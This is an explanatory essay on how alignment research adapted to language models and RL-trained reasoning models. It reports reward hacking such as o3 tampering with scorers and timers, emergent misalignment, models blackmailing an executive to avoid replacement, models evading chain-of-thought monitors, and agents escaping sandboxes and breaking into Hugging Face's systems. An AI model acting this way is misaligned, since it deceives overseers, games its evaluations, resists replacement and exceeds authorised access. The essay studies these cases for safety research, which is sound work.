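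In the older picture, a system's goal is the same as the goal visible in its behaviour. A chess program's goal is to win, and it plays like someone trying to win. A language model, by contrast, can continue a story by writing plausible plans for both the detective and the murderer. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and compared the model to a law of physics, which governs how people and rocks move but shares none of the people's aims. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar comparison in 2020, likening GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

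Language models and reward-trained agents behave differently because their training objectives differ. Suppose that in 70 percent of stories with a certain opening the captain surrenders, and in the rest he fights. If a model gives surrender a probability *q*, its average loss is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.7 this is about 0.61, and at *q* = 0.99 it is about 1.39. The loss is lowest when *q* matches the proportion in the text, whether or not surrender is good for the captain. An agent rewarded for keeping the captain alive would choose the safer option every time.

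Janus concluded that a predictor can simulate characters with any goals and any level of competence up to its own. For example, it can predict a bad chess move because a beginner would play it. In pretraining, the predictor also has no direct incentive to control its instructions, since it never influences the text it receives. A character can disappear when the scene changes, and the training objective does not reward the model for keeping that character alive. Several worries about self-preservation that seemed to follow from training on reward therefore do not follow from training on prediction.

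A predictor with no goals of its own can still be dangerous. The model may simulate a competent criminal if a user asks for one, and software could then carry out the character's plans. Janus's argument also assumes that the network learned only to predict text and did not acquire a separate goal, which raises the inner alignment problem again. RLHF also changes the training objective. A company that uses it to make a model reliably play one character, the assistant, has a product that the idea of a pure predictor describes less well.

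The view suggested different safety work. Researchers could study which character a set of instructions produces and why it sometimes gives way to another. Some also explored using a predictor to produce research, for example by asking it to predict papers from a world where people had worked on alignment for much longer. But a very capable model might reasonably predict that another AI had written those papers, and then imitate that AI.

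### Whether the change was good news

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike saw the shift toward language models as good for alignment. A few years earlier, he recalled, general AI had seemed likely to come from RL agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would have learned to survive and win, but little about human values. Language models had already learned a great deal about what people value from human writing, and developers could give them instructions in ordinary language. In 2018, Leike and colleagues could only hope that an agent would have learned concepts such as fairness before people began to train its goals.

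Leike also aimed to build a system that could do alignment research better than people could, which was a more modest goal than solving every alignment problem. People would still be able to check its work, he thought, because judging research was easier than producing it. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". OpenAI backed it with a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and committed 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike said the team's goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, so it never tested the plan as he had proposed.

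Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models undercut some of the field's earlier fears. His first example was a household robot. In a 2019 blog post, Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had warned that household robots trained by reinforcement learning could cause side effects, such as breaking a vase. They explicitly set aside the separate problem of robots failing in unfamiliar situations. Barnett asked what people would conclude if somebody built a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleaned a room well, broke nothing, obeyed ordinary moral rules and let its owner switch it off. He thought the blog post, read plainly, implied that a substantial part of the problem would then be solved. He expected many safety researchers to reply that this had never been the hard part.

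Some researchers could fairly give that reply. Christiano answered that he had long expected AI systems to be good at predicting what people would approve of, well before the systems were dangerous. He worried more about proposals too complicated for people to judge, and about systems that behave well only until they get a chance to behave badly. But he shared some of Barnett's frustration. He wrote that Yudkowsky, by all appearances, had not expected AI systems to even be able to talk before they showed potentially catastrophic misalignment.

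Barnett gave the fuller version of his argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky had told a story in which a man asks a wish-granting device to get his mother far from the centre of a burning building, and the device throws her out of it. The man also wanted her alive and unhurt, so the story illustrates how much people leave unsaid. MIRI's researchers had called the task of picking out the outcomes people actually value "value identification", and Nate Soares had written in 2016 that extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

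GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually understood such a wish as the person making it intended. Barnett accepted that this alone proved little, since MIRI had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand people. But he argued that a programmer could also describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. That would be close to the function MIRI had wanted to specify. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he left open how hard it would be to make a system pursue the function.

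Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right goal into a system's preferences. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because developers would have to transfer all that detail by an unreliable process, and a system that can describe the details does not necessarily act on them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked for a specific way to use GPT-4's understanding to control a superintelligence. Another participant pointed out that a program could also phone a random person and ask what was good, which nobody would call a solution to alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, but a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

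MIRI's older papers support its reply on this point. Its 2017 technical agenda stated that a system intelligent enough to work out its designers' intentions must also be built to pursue them. It compared such a system with people, who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway. But Barnett was right that MIRI had also treated specifying values as a serious difficulty. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that they had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's level in language before it matched people in general scientific ability. If understanding comes early, developers have years to use it in training, a possibility MIRI had hardly considered in its earlier writing.

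The disagreement was partly about what would count as evidence that a system cares. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences rather than having them. Vojta Kovařík's standard was more useful. He was willing to say that current models cared about people's preferences, but he wanted them to do so robustly, in new situations and under strong pressure to achieve something else. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, make models that users could not trick into breaking their rules.

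Barnett's proposed function faces a related problem. A judgement as good as an average person's may be adequate for ordinary outcomes but not for outcomes that an optimiser selects because the judge rates them highly. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they selected answers that the smaller model scored highly, the true score first rose and then fell. For the method of picking the best of many answers, it followed

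*d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to 0 when *d* is 10. The experiment used an artificial judge, but it shows why knowing human values fairly well does not make it safe to maximise a score based on that knowledge.

Evidence from 2025 supported both sides. In April OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' ratings, and that this had weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check. The behavior closely matches the kind of deception that Kenton and colleagues had defined in 2021. But users noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI could reverse it.

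In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and several models from other companies did so nearly as often. Some wrote that blackmail was unethical and then chose it anyway. This is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people value and acting on it. It is weaker evidence about how often models would do this in practice, because the researchers deliberately left few other options. A model that continues a story might also blackmail the executive because blackmail seems to fit the plot. In a version where Claude had to judge whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the cases where it wrote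 that the situation was real and in about 7 percent of those where it wrote that the situation was a test.

Some researchers who still consider alignment unsolved think current models have turned out well. Evan Hubinger, who had described deceptive alignment in 2019, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He found it a close call whether he would rather trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical person. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Hubinger and Leike both regard overseeing systems smarter than people as the main test still to come, and that Leike said researchers were working "on easy mode" until then. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) is more optimistic, though it distinguishes a tractable problem from a solved one. It argues that nobody could convey human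 values to a computer ten years earlier and that people now can, so arguments from before about 2022 need to be reassessed.

That reassessment depends on how developers keep building the systems. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that language models were a potentially safe route because they learned to imitate people. RL rewards a model for solving problems, so nothing in the training limits it to human ability or to methods that people would use. On this view, the good news of 2022 applied to models that got most of their abilities from predicting human text, and developers were already beginning to add much more RL.

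## Reinforcement learning on language models, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes a long chain of thought (its intermediate reasoning) before it answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (RL) to improve that reasoning. Other companies soon released similar systems, called reasoning models. For several years developers had used RL mostly to make language models follow instructions and avoid offensive output, but now much of the models' skill also came from RL. This made the old fears about reward-seeking agents relevant again, although these agents had already been trained on trillions of words of text before RL began.

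### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, which lacked o1's training, solved 12 percent. Scores for o1 rose steadily with more RL and with more time to reason about each problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked.

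The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a first version called R1-Zero, which learned by repeating three steps:

1. The model receives a question in mathematics, programming or logic and writes 16 attempts, each with reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A program checks the answers. It compares a mathematical result with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. An attempt earns reward for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format.
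3. Training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The size of the push in step 3 depends on an attempt's advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.58. Training therefore reinforces a right answer most strongly when right answers are rare, and the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

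This reward does not depend on how the model reasons. Yet over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero began to write longer chains of thought, check its own work and try other approaches. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

Guo and colleagues called this "pure" RL because the model was not trained on worked examples of reasoning between pretraining and RL. But R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even a random game of Go ends with a winner, which gives the network something to learn from. A language model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost certainly never earn its first reward. DeepSeek's pretrained model already answered AIME problems correctly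 in about one in six attempts, and RL could strengthen whatever it did in the correct ones.

Starting from human text also had advantages for safety. Developers could explain rules to a language model in ordinary language, which was impossible with the agents that played Atari games. OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules this way and trained it to reason about them. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o1-preview responded safely 93 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o.

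The source of the reward had changed, however. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that when developers trained models only by pretraining and human feedback, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had produced or judged. R1-Zero's reward came from a program that checked answers. Guo and colleagues chose this kind of reward because they had seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale RL. In the last RL stage of the finished R1, they limited preference-based rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps. In 2018 Leike and colleagues had hoped that learned reward models would replace hand-written reward functions, but DeepSeek went back to hand-written rules for mathematics and code. Such rules are harder to exploit as long as they measure the right thing.

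### Reward hacking returns

In 2025 the clearest evidence that rules could still fail came from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a report by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do without help. It described models that tampered with the scoring of programming tasks. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. Its program found the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

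METR tested an early version of o3 on two collections of tasks. The model hacked the reward in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, the larger collection, and in roughly 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, which contains research engineering tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. METR suggested that reward hacking was more common on RE-Bench partly because the model could read the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model on them with different supporting software. The counts may be too low, since METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs each missed cases that the other caught.

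Unlike the agent that steered a boat in circles around a lagoon in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race, o3 could describe what its users wanted. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no each time. METR then tested different added instructions on another task, running each version 20 times. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, the model still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

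This supports Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett that a system can know what people value without acting on it. It also fits Turner's account of reward. The model received no reward for high scores in METR's tests. Training had probably strengthened the habit of exploiting scoring programs, which carried over to tests that resembled training. A model that had come to want high scores for their own sake would behave the same way, so the tests do not show which explanation is right. METR also acknowledged that o3 might have treated some tasks as games in which unusual solutions were welcome, and the stories about real consequences were contrived enough that the model might not have believed them.

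Although METR paid people for high scores on the same tasks, it knew of only one case of a person cheating in this way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly in tests unrelated to programming. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training on invented documents, then trained it by RL on tasks where those methods worked. Researchers call the result emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model to misbehave in those other situations.

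Outsiders could not check the result directly, since Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. At the UK government's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four models that anyone can download (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They used Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most of the training set-ups.

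In the other version, the instructions did not mention the loopholes, and the models learned about them from about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues averaged each cheating model's rate of misaligned answers over six tests. The average was 12.8 and 10.0 percent in the two training runs of the smaller Olmo model, and 6.3 and 5.7 percent in those of the larger one. Most of the misaligned answers came from one test, Frame Colleague. In the run with the highest average, the model failed that test 65 percent of the time and the other five about 2 percent of the time on average.

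Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model trained with loopholes was clearly more misaligned than the version trained without them. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because the version trained without loopholes had also drifted towards misalignment. In two of the four models, the invented documents raised misalignment before any RL, which Anthropic had not found. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, one model became significantly less misaligned. They concluded that the training reliably produced reward hacking but did not reliably produce misalignment. The Anthropic result is therefore probably real, but nobody yet knows which details of the training cause it.

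One possible explanation is that the model has read human text, which tends to describe cheats as dishonest in other ways as well. If a language model can play many characters, as Janus argued, training it to cheat may also make it more likely to play the kind of character who would frame a colleague. An agent trained from scratch on a boat-racing game could hardly have this problem, because it has never encountered the idea of a cheat. If this explanation is right, the danger comes from combining RL with human concepts, which neither the RL researchers of 2016 nor most early writers on language models had studied.

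Other problems from the older lists came back in new settings. A model that works on somebody's computer closely resembles the 1994 planner that deleted files to free space. OpenAI now tests its models in simulated workplaces for data loss, unauthorised transactions and attempts to bypass controls. The blackmail attempts in the 2025 experiment were the kind of resistance to shutdown that had worried theorists of rational agents.

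In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR (2026) investigated and concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. This is closer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box than the CoastRunners boat was, because these agents investigated how their success would be measured, while the boat had happened on a behavior that scored well. The comparison is still loose, because the score on a test is not the reward that shaped the model, and the investigators had to infer the agents' motives.

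### Reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models write down much of their reasoning, which gives researchers evidence that nobody had with the Atari agents. A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads this reasoning and flags signs of intended misbehaviour. Developers can then block the action or examine it more closely.

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect such monitoring to work. The first is that a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory on a hard enough problem. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can carry out one step of a calculation. To solve a problem with 1,000 steps, each of which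 depends on the one before, the model would have to write at least ten tokens.

The second reason is that models often reason in writing even when they don't need to. This habit is useful but less dependable, since training could remove it. For example, a penalty on long answers might teach a model to skip writing out steps it can do without writing.

RL that rewards only the final answer also puts little pressure on a model's reasoning, because the model gains nothing by making that reasoning look innocent. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a fault in a test. Replies to users are less revealing than this reasoning, because developers reward replies that look helpful and harmless.

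To try this kind of monitoring, METR wrote instructions for a language model to detect reward hacking, and OpenAI ran this monitor on o3's private reasoning for 2,752 earlier requests. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones from the rest. The researchers confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed cheating, and they could follow it even though o3 often did not write complete English sentences. In another experiment that summer, METR (2025) gave models clues to the answers. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect this.

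That result supports the first of the two reasons, but it does not cover dangerous acts that take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warned that an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety when the task is easy enough for the model to do without one. Golechha and colleagues saw an example of this in some of their runs, where the model reasoned towards an honest solution and then cheated in its answer.

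Developers can also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence by rewarding or punishing what the model writes in it. OpenAI decided in 2024 not to train o1's raw chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users, so that it would remain informative. It then hid the text from users, partly because the unfiltered reasoning might be objectionable and partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek, by contrast, scored R1's reasoning along with its answers when training it to be harmless. By OpenAI's argument, this made the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of what the model would do. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. The language reward made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Korbak and colleagues thought some forms of training on the reasoning might improve safety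 enough to justify a small loss in monitoring.

METR applied the same caution to reward hacking. A developer who punishes every hack that a monitor catches will see fewer hacks, but some of the remaining ones may be harder to notice. METR preferred to use the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and then fix them. Even this may have some effect on how models reason, since over many rounds of training developers keep the models whose reasoning did not raise an alarm.

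In 2025 researchers had no agreed way to measure how well a model's chain of thought could be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed asking a capable language model to rate the reasoning's legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in it). These ratings take little enough compute that developers can repeat them throughout training, but they would not show whether a model can hide its intentions when it has a reason to.

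OpenAI tested that more directly before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside text about something else, so it suggested that the risk might be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

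The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also noted that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which the model was asked to evade. Both points are reasonable, but if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

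Some of the concern was about Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once before the model writes a token. In the example above, four passes through 100 layers would allow 400 steps per token, so the 1,000-step problem would need only three tokens instead of ten. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take this design further, until models no longer needed readable reasoning, though they did not necessarily blame the design for Astra's lower monitorability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead an effort to create an industry standard.

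Kokotajlo, Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers had co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing a design. OpenAI measured monitorability and published the results. Gizmodo quotes a safety document for the model that calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI still released the model, which was consistent with the paper's advice because the paper set no level of monitorability below which a company should stop.

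### Leike's reassessment

Jan Leike argued in 2022 that language models made alignment easier because they learn about human values from text. By 2025 he was at Anthropic and less confident. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he explained that the growth of RL could have undone this advantage. Long training on tasks might have produced agents that sought power or protection to achieve their goals and learned to deceive people. Early reasoning models did show worrying signs, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheating on programming tests and o3 often lying. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he later said "didn't age well".

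He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. In these audits, one AI agent puts the model being tested in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and a second model judges its response. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Simple remedies also seemed to work. Anthropic added some training examples and rewards aimed at the kind of behaviour seen in the blackmail experiment, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate of such behaviour was close to zero.

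An audit is less convincing if the model can tell it is being audited. Leike reported that Anthropic had found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. The model then suspected tests less often and also misbehaved less. If suspicion had been the main reason for its good behaviour, removing the data should have made it misbehave more. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, though it comes from one model and the company that sells it.

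Leike did not claim that these methods would work on systems whose actions people can't understand. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for difficult tasks without clear right answers, and had made little progress. He still planned to have a model do the harder alignment research, and argued that people could check the model's work as long as the model was about as capable as they were. Developers could also measure progress in several areas of alignment research, including audits.

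METR had described an obstacle to this plan in 2025. A company can measure how fast a program runs or how well a network predicts text, but much alignment research has no such measure. Models that exploit weak measures might therefore speed up work on making AI more capable while producing alignment research that only looks good. A reader of Leike's essay added that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, and nobody will be able to notice. Leike's proposal to repeat the most interesting results many times would catch chance errors but not errors that every copy shares.

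The incidents of 2026 made his optimism harder to defend. Between March and June, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped restricted environments to cheat on tasks. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

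People who had long distrusted RL can reasonably see their fears confirmed. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* had warned that agents rewarded for results would find methods that no person would use, and Christiano had worried years earlier that long-term RL would make systems harder to align. The Hugging Face attack also shows a limit of Leike's evidence, because a near-zero rate of blackmail in an audit is little help in predicting what an agent will do when it is trying to understand a scorer. But the incidents do not show that RL gave the agents a lasting hidden goal, which was the worst of the older fears. Agents in a cybersecurity test are already supposed to break into things, and the surprise was how far beyond the test they went. OpenAI's finding that Astra stays within its authorised limits better than Sol gives some support to Leike's view that developers can reduce such behaviour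 once they have seen it.

A problem that looks solvable, as Leike describes alignment, can still carry a large risk. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent.

### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers had also relied on an expectation about how AI systems get their abilities. When they began to regulate the most capable models, around 2023, the best predictor of ability was the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure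 that September in its law on frontier models, SB 53. Such thresholds are attractive because a company can estimate its computing before training starts and most developers fall far below them.

RL weakens the link between training computing and ability, even under laws such as California's that count RL as training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated 512 attempts in each of 10,400 RL steps. If every attempt had reached its maximum length, the total would have been about 0.2 trillion tokens, or 1.4 percent of the number used in pretraining. Tokens are only a rough measure of computing, since the model has to generate each attempt and then train on it. But RL raised the model's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent and would hardly have changed its position relative to a legal computing threshold. Developers have expanded RL since then, so it probably accounts for a larger share of training computing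 in newer models.

Longer reasoning causes a different problem because it uses computing after training has finished. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offered a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

effective size = *t* + 0.7*i*

Here *t* is the exponent when training compute is written as a power of ten, and *i* is the number of tenfold increases the developer or user has made in the compute used per answer. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below both thresholds. If it uses 10,000 times as much compute per answer, *i* is 4 and the effective size is 24 + 2.8 = 26.8, which is above both. It is still legally a small model because its training compute has not changed.

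Ord noted that extra reasoning helps most with tasks that have checkable answers or take people a long time, and that many methods stop improving after a certain point. It is also expensive, so people might use it only for a few important problems. Ord thought the expense could be useful, because if the first AI systems to match human workers cost more than the workers, researchers and governments would have some time to study them before companies used them widely. His suggestion that growth in pretraining might be coming to an end looks weaker now, since Leike reports that pretraining continued to improve.

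A law could count the computing a model uses to produce answers, but Ord pointed out that it would then regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself. The same model might be above the threshold for a customer who pays for long reasoning and below it for everyone else. He considered a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover the model in the example but make the rule more complicated.

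Ord's last concern was that companies might use long reasoning inside training, in a cycle like Christiano's iterated amplification but without a person to guide each round. A model reasons at length, the developer trains a new model to give the same answers immediately, and the new model then reasons at length. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in this way, and by the end it played at about professional level even without searching ahead. Ord did not know whether the cycle would work for language models, but if it did, it might quickly make them more capable. A company could then get far ahead of its public products without outsiders knowing, because in Ord's reading the EU threshold requires oversight only once a company deploys a model. He recommended that companies disclose the abilities of their internal models.

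*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen but aren't enough on their own. It sorts methods of governing models at runtime into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each method is to practical use. Regulators who relied on chain-of-thought monitoring would need companies to keep building models whose reasoning people can read.

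## Agendas that expect something other than language models

Many safety plans depend on an unstated assumption about how companies will build AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan for Google DeepMind, explicitly assumes that the current paradigm will continue and describes what the plan would lose if it didn't. Other researchers expect a different method to produce general AI, or want one to, and have built safety agendas around it.

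### DeepMind's assumption

Several of the thirty people who wrote the plan had worked under an earlier expectation about the route to general AI. Krakovna and Legg had co-written the gridworlds paper, Turner had worked on side effects, and Anca Dragan had co-written the off-switch game paper.

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as methods that use growing amounts of computing and data for learning and search. They consider two ways their assumption could fail: progress might stall before AI becomes dangerous, or a new paradigm might replace the current one.

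They argued against a stall by pointing out that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year. Better algorithms had also halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months, so effective computing had grown about elevenfold a year. They relied on a forecast that there would be enough power, chips and data by 2030 for a training run with 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4. At fourfold growth a year, an increase of that size takes a little under seven years.

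Shah and colleagues argued that current methods were unlikely to be replaced, because companies had already bought hardware and trained staff for them. They also knew of no mature competitor. As long as current methods keep improving, investors have little reason to fund unproven ones. The expectation that these methods will last is therefore partly self-fulfilling, in the way sociologists of technology describe, though Shah and colleagues noted that rising costs could also push investors towards cheaper alternatives.

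If progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but the danger would also shrink. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach, which relies on scalable oversight, extra training on the cases where models are most likely to fail, and monitoring.

However, the definition of the current paradigm is so broad that a new method could undermine the plan without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues give two examples of a violation: programs that hardly learn and brain emulation. A reinforcement learning agent trained from scratch would still count as the current paradigm, yet the plan concentrates on large pretrained models. It also postpones the problem of "goal drift", in which a system learns so much while in use that its goals change. Shah and colleagues thought existing models learned too little in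 use for this to be a near-term concern, but it would become urgent if a system kept learning for as long as it ran.

### Brain-like AI and the source of kindness

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects somebody to build general AI by working out how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns, or by reinventing its method. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he guessed that language models would stop improving before they became general AI. He sets a high bar for that term, using it for something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. Unlike an emulated person, an AI that learned the way the cortex does need not have human goals.

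The AI Byrnes imagines has a world model that predicts events, an actor that proposes plans, and a critic that estimates how much reward each plan will bring. A reward function corrects the critic afterwards. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem do this job in people, for example by making food pleasant to someone who is hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning.

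In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argued that this design is much more dangerous than a language model. Pretraining makes a model write what people would write, so it acquires kind habits along with skills. An agent that learns only from reward gains only information from watching people. If it sees Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream, but it has no reason to join the queue unless it already wants some. Similarly, it could learn exactly how people help one another without wanting to help anyone.

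Byrnes attributes about 99 percent of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation. He supports this with guessed figures for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1 percent, human feedback to 1 percent, and RL with checkable answers to 30 percent. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, pretraining, which is the imitation stage, contributes about 156 bits and the later stages about 8, so imitation accounts for 95 percent of the total.

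These figures support his claim about where skill comes from, but they are weaker evidence about motives. A few bits of RL can matter a great deal if they determine whether a model solves a problem or tampers with the scorer, as o3 did. Byrnes accepts that more RL would make language models more ruthless, but he expects brain-like AI to be worse because it would have no human text to imitate.

All of a brain-like agent's motives would have to come from its reward function, so Byrnes expects failures like that of the CoastRunners boat to return. He doubts that developers could solve the problem by training a second network to recognise good behaviour, as they do in RLHF. RLHF makes small adjustments to a model that can already write, whereas a brain-like agent would have to learn everything from its reward, and with training that strong it would learn to exploit the second network's mistakes.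 A human supervisor has a similar weakness. If she rewards profit and punishes every lie she detects, an agent earns the most reward by lying only when she can't check.

Byrnes also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise such an agent. If the agent has spent six months planning a company, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without knowing what it learned in that time. To find out, the supervisor would have to repeat much of the work.

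Byrnes proposes to remedy this by working out which innate rewards make people kind and adapting them for AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) concentrates on two. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend admires you. An AI with only the first might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes the second would make it take pride in being honest and helpful, and so also care about how it achieves its aims. He would leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights.

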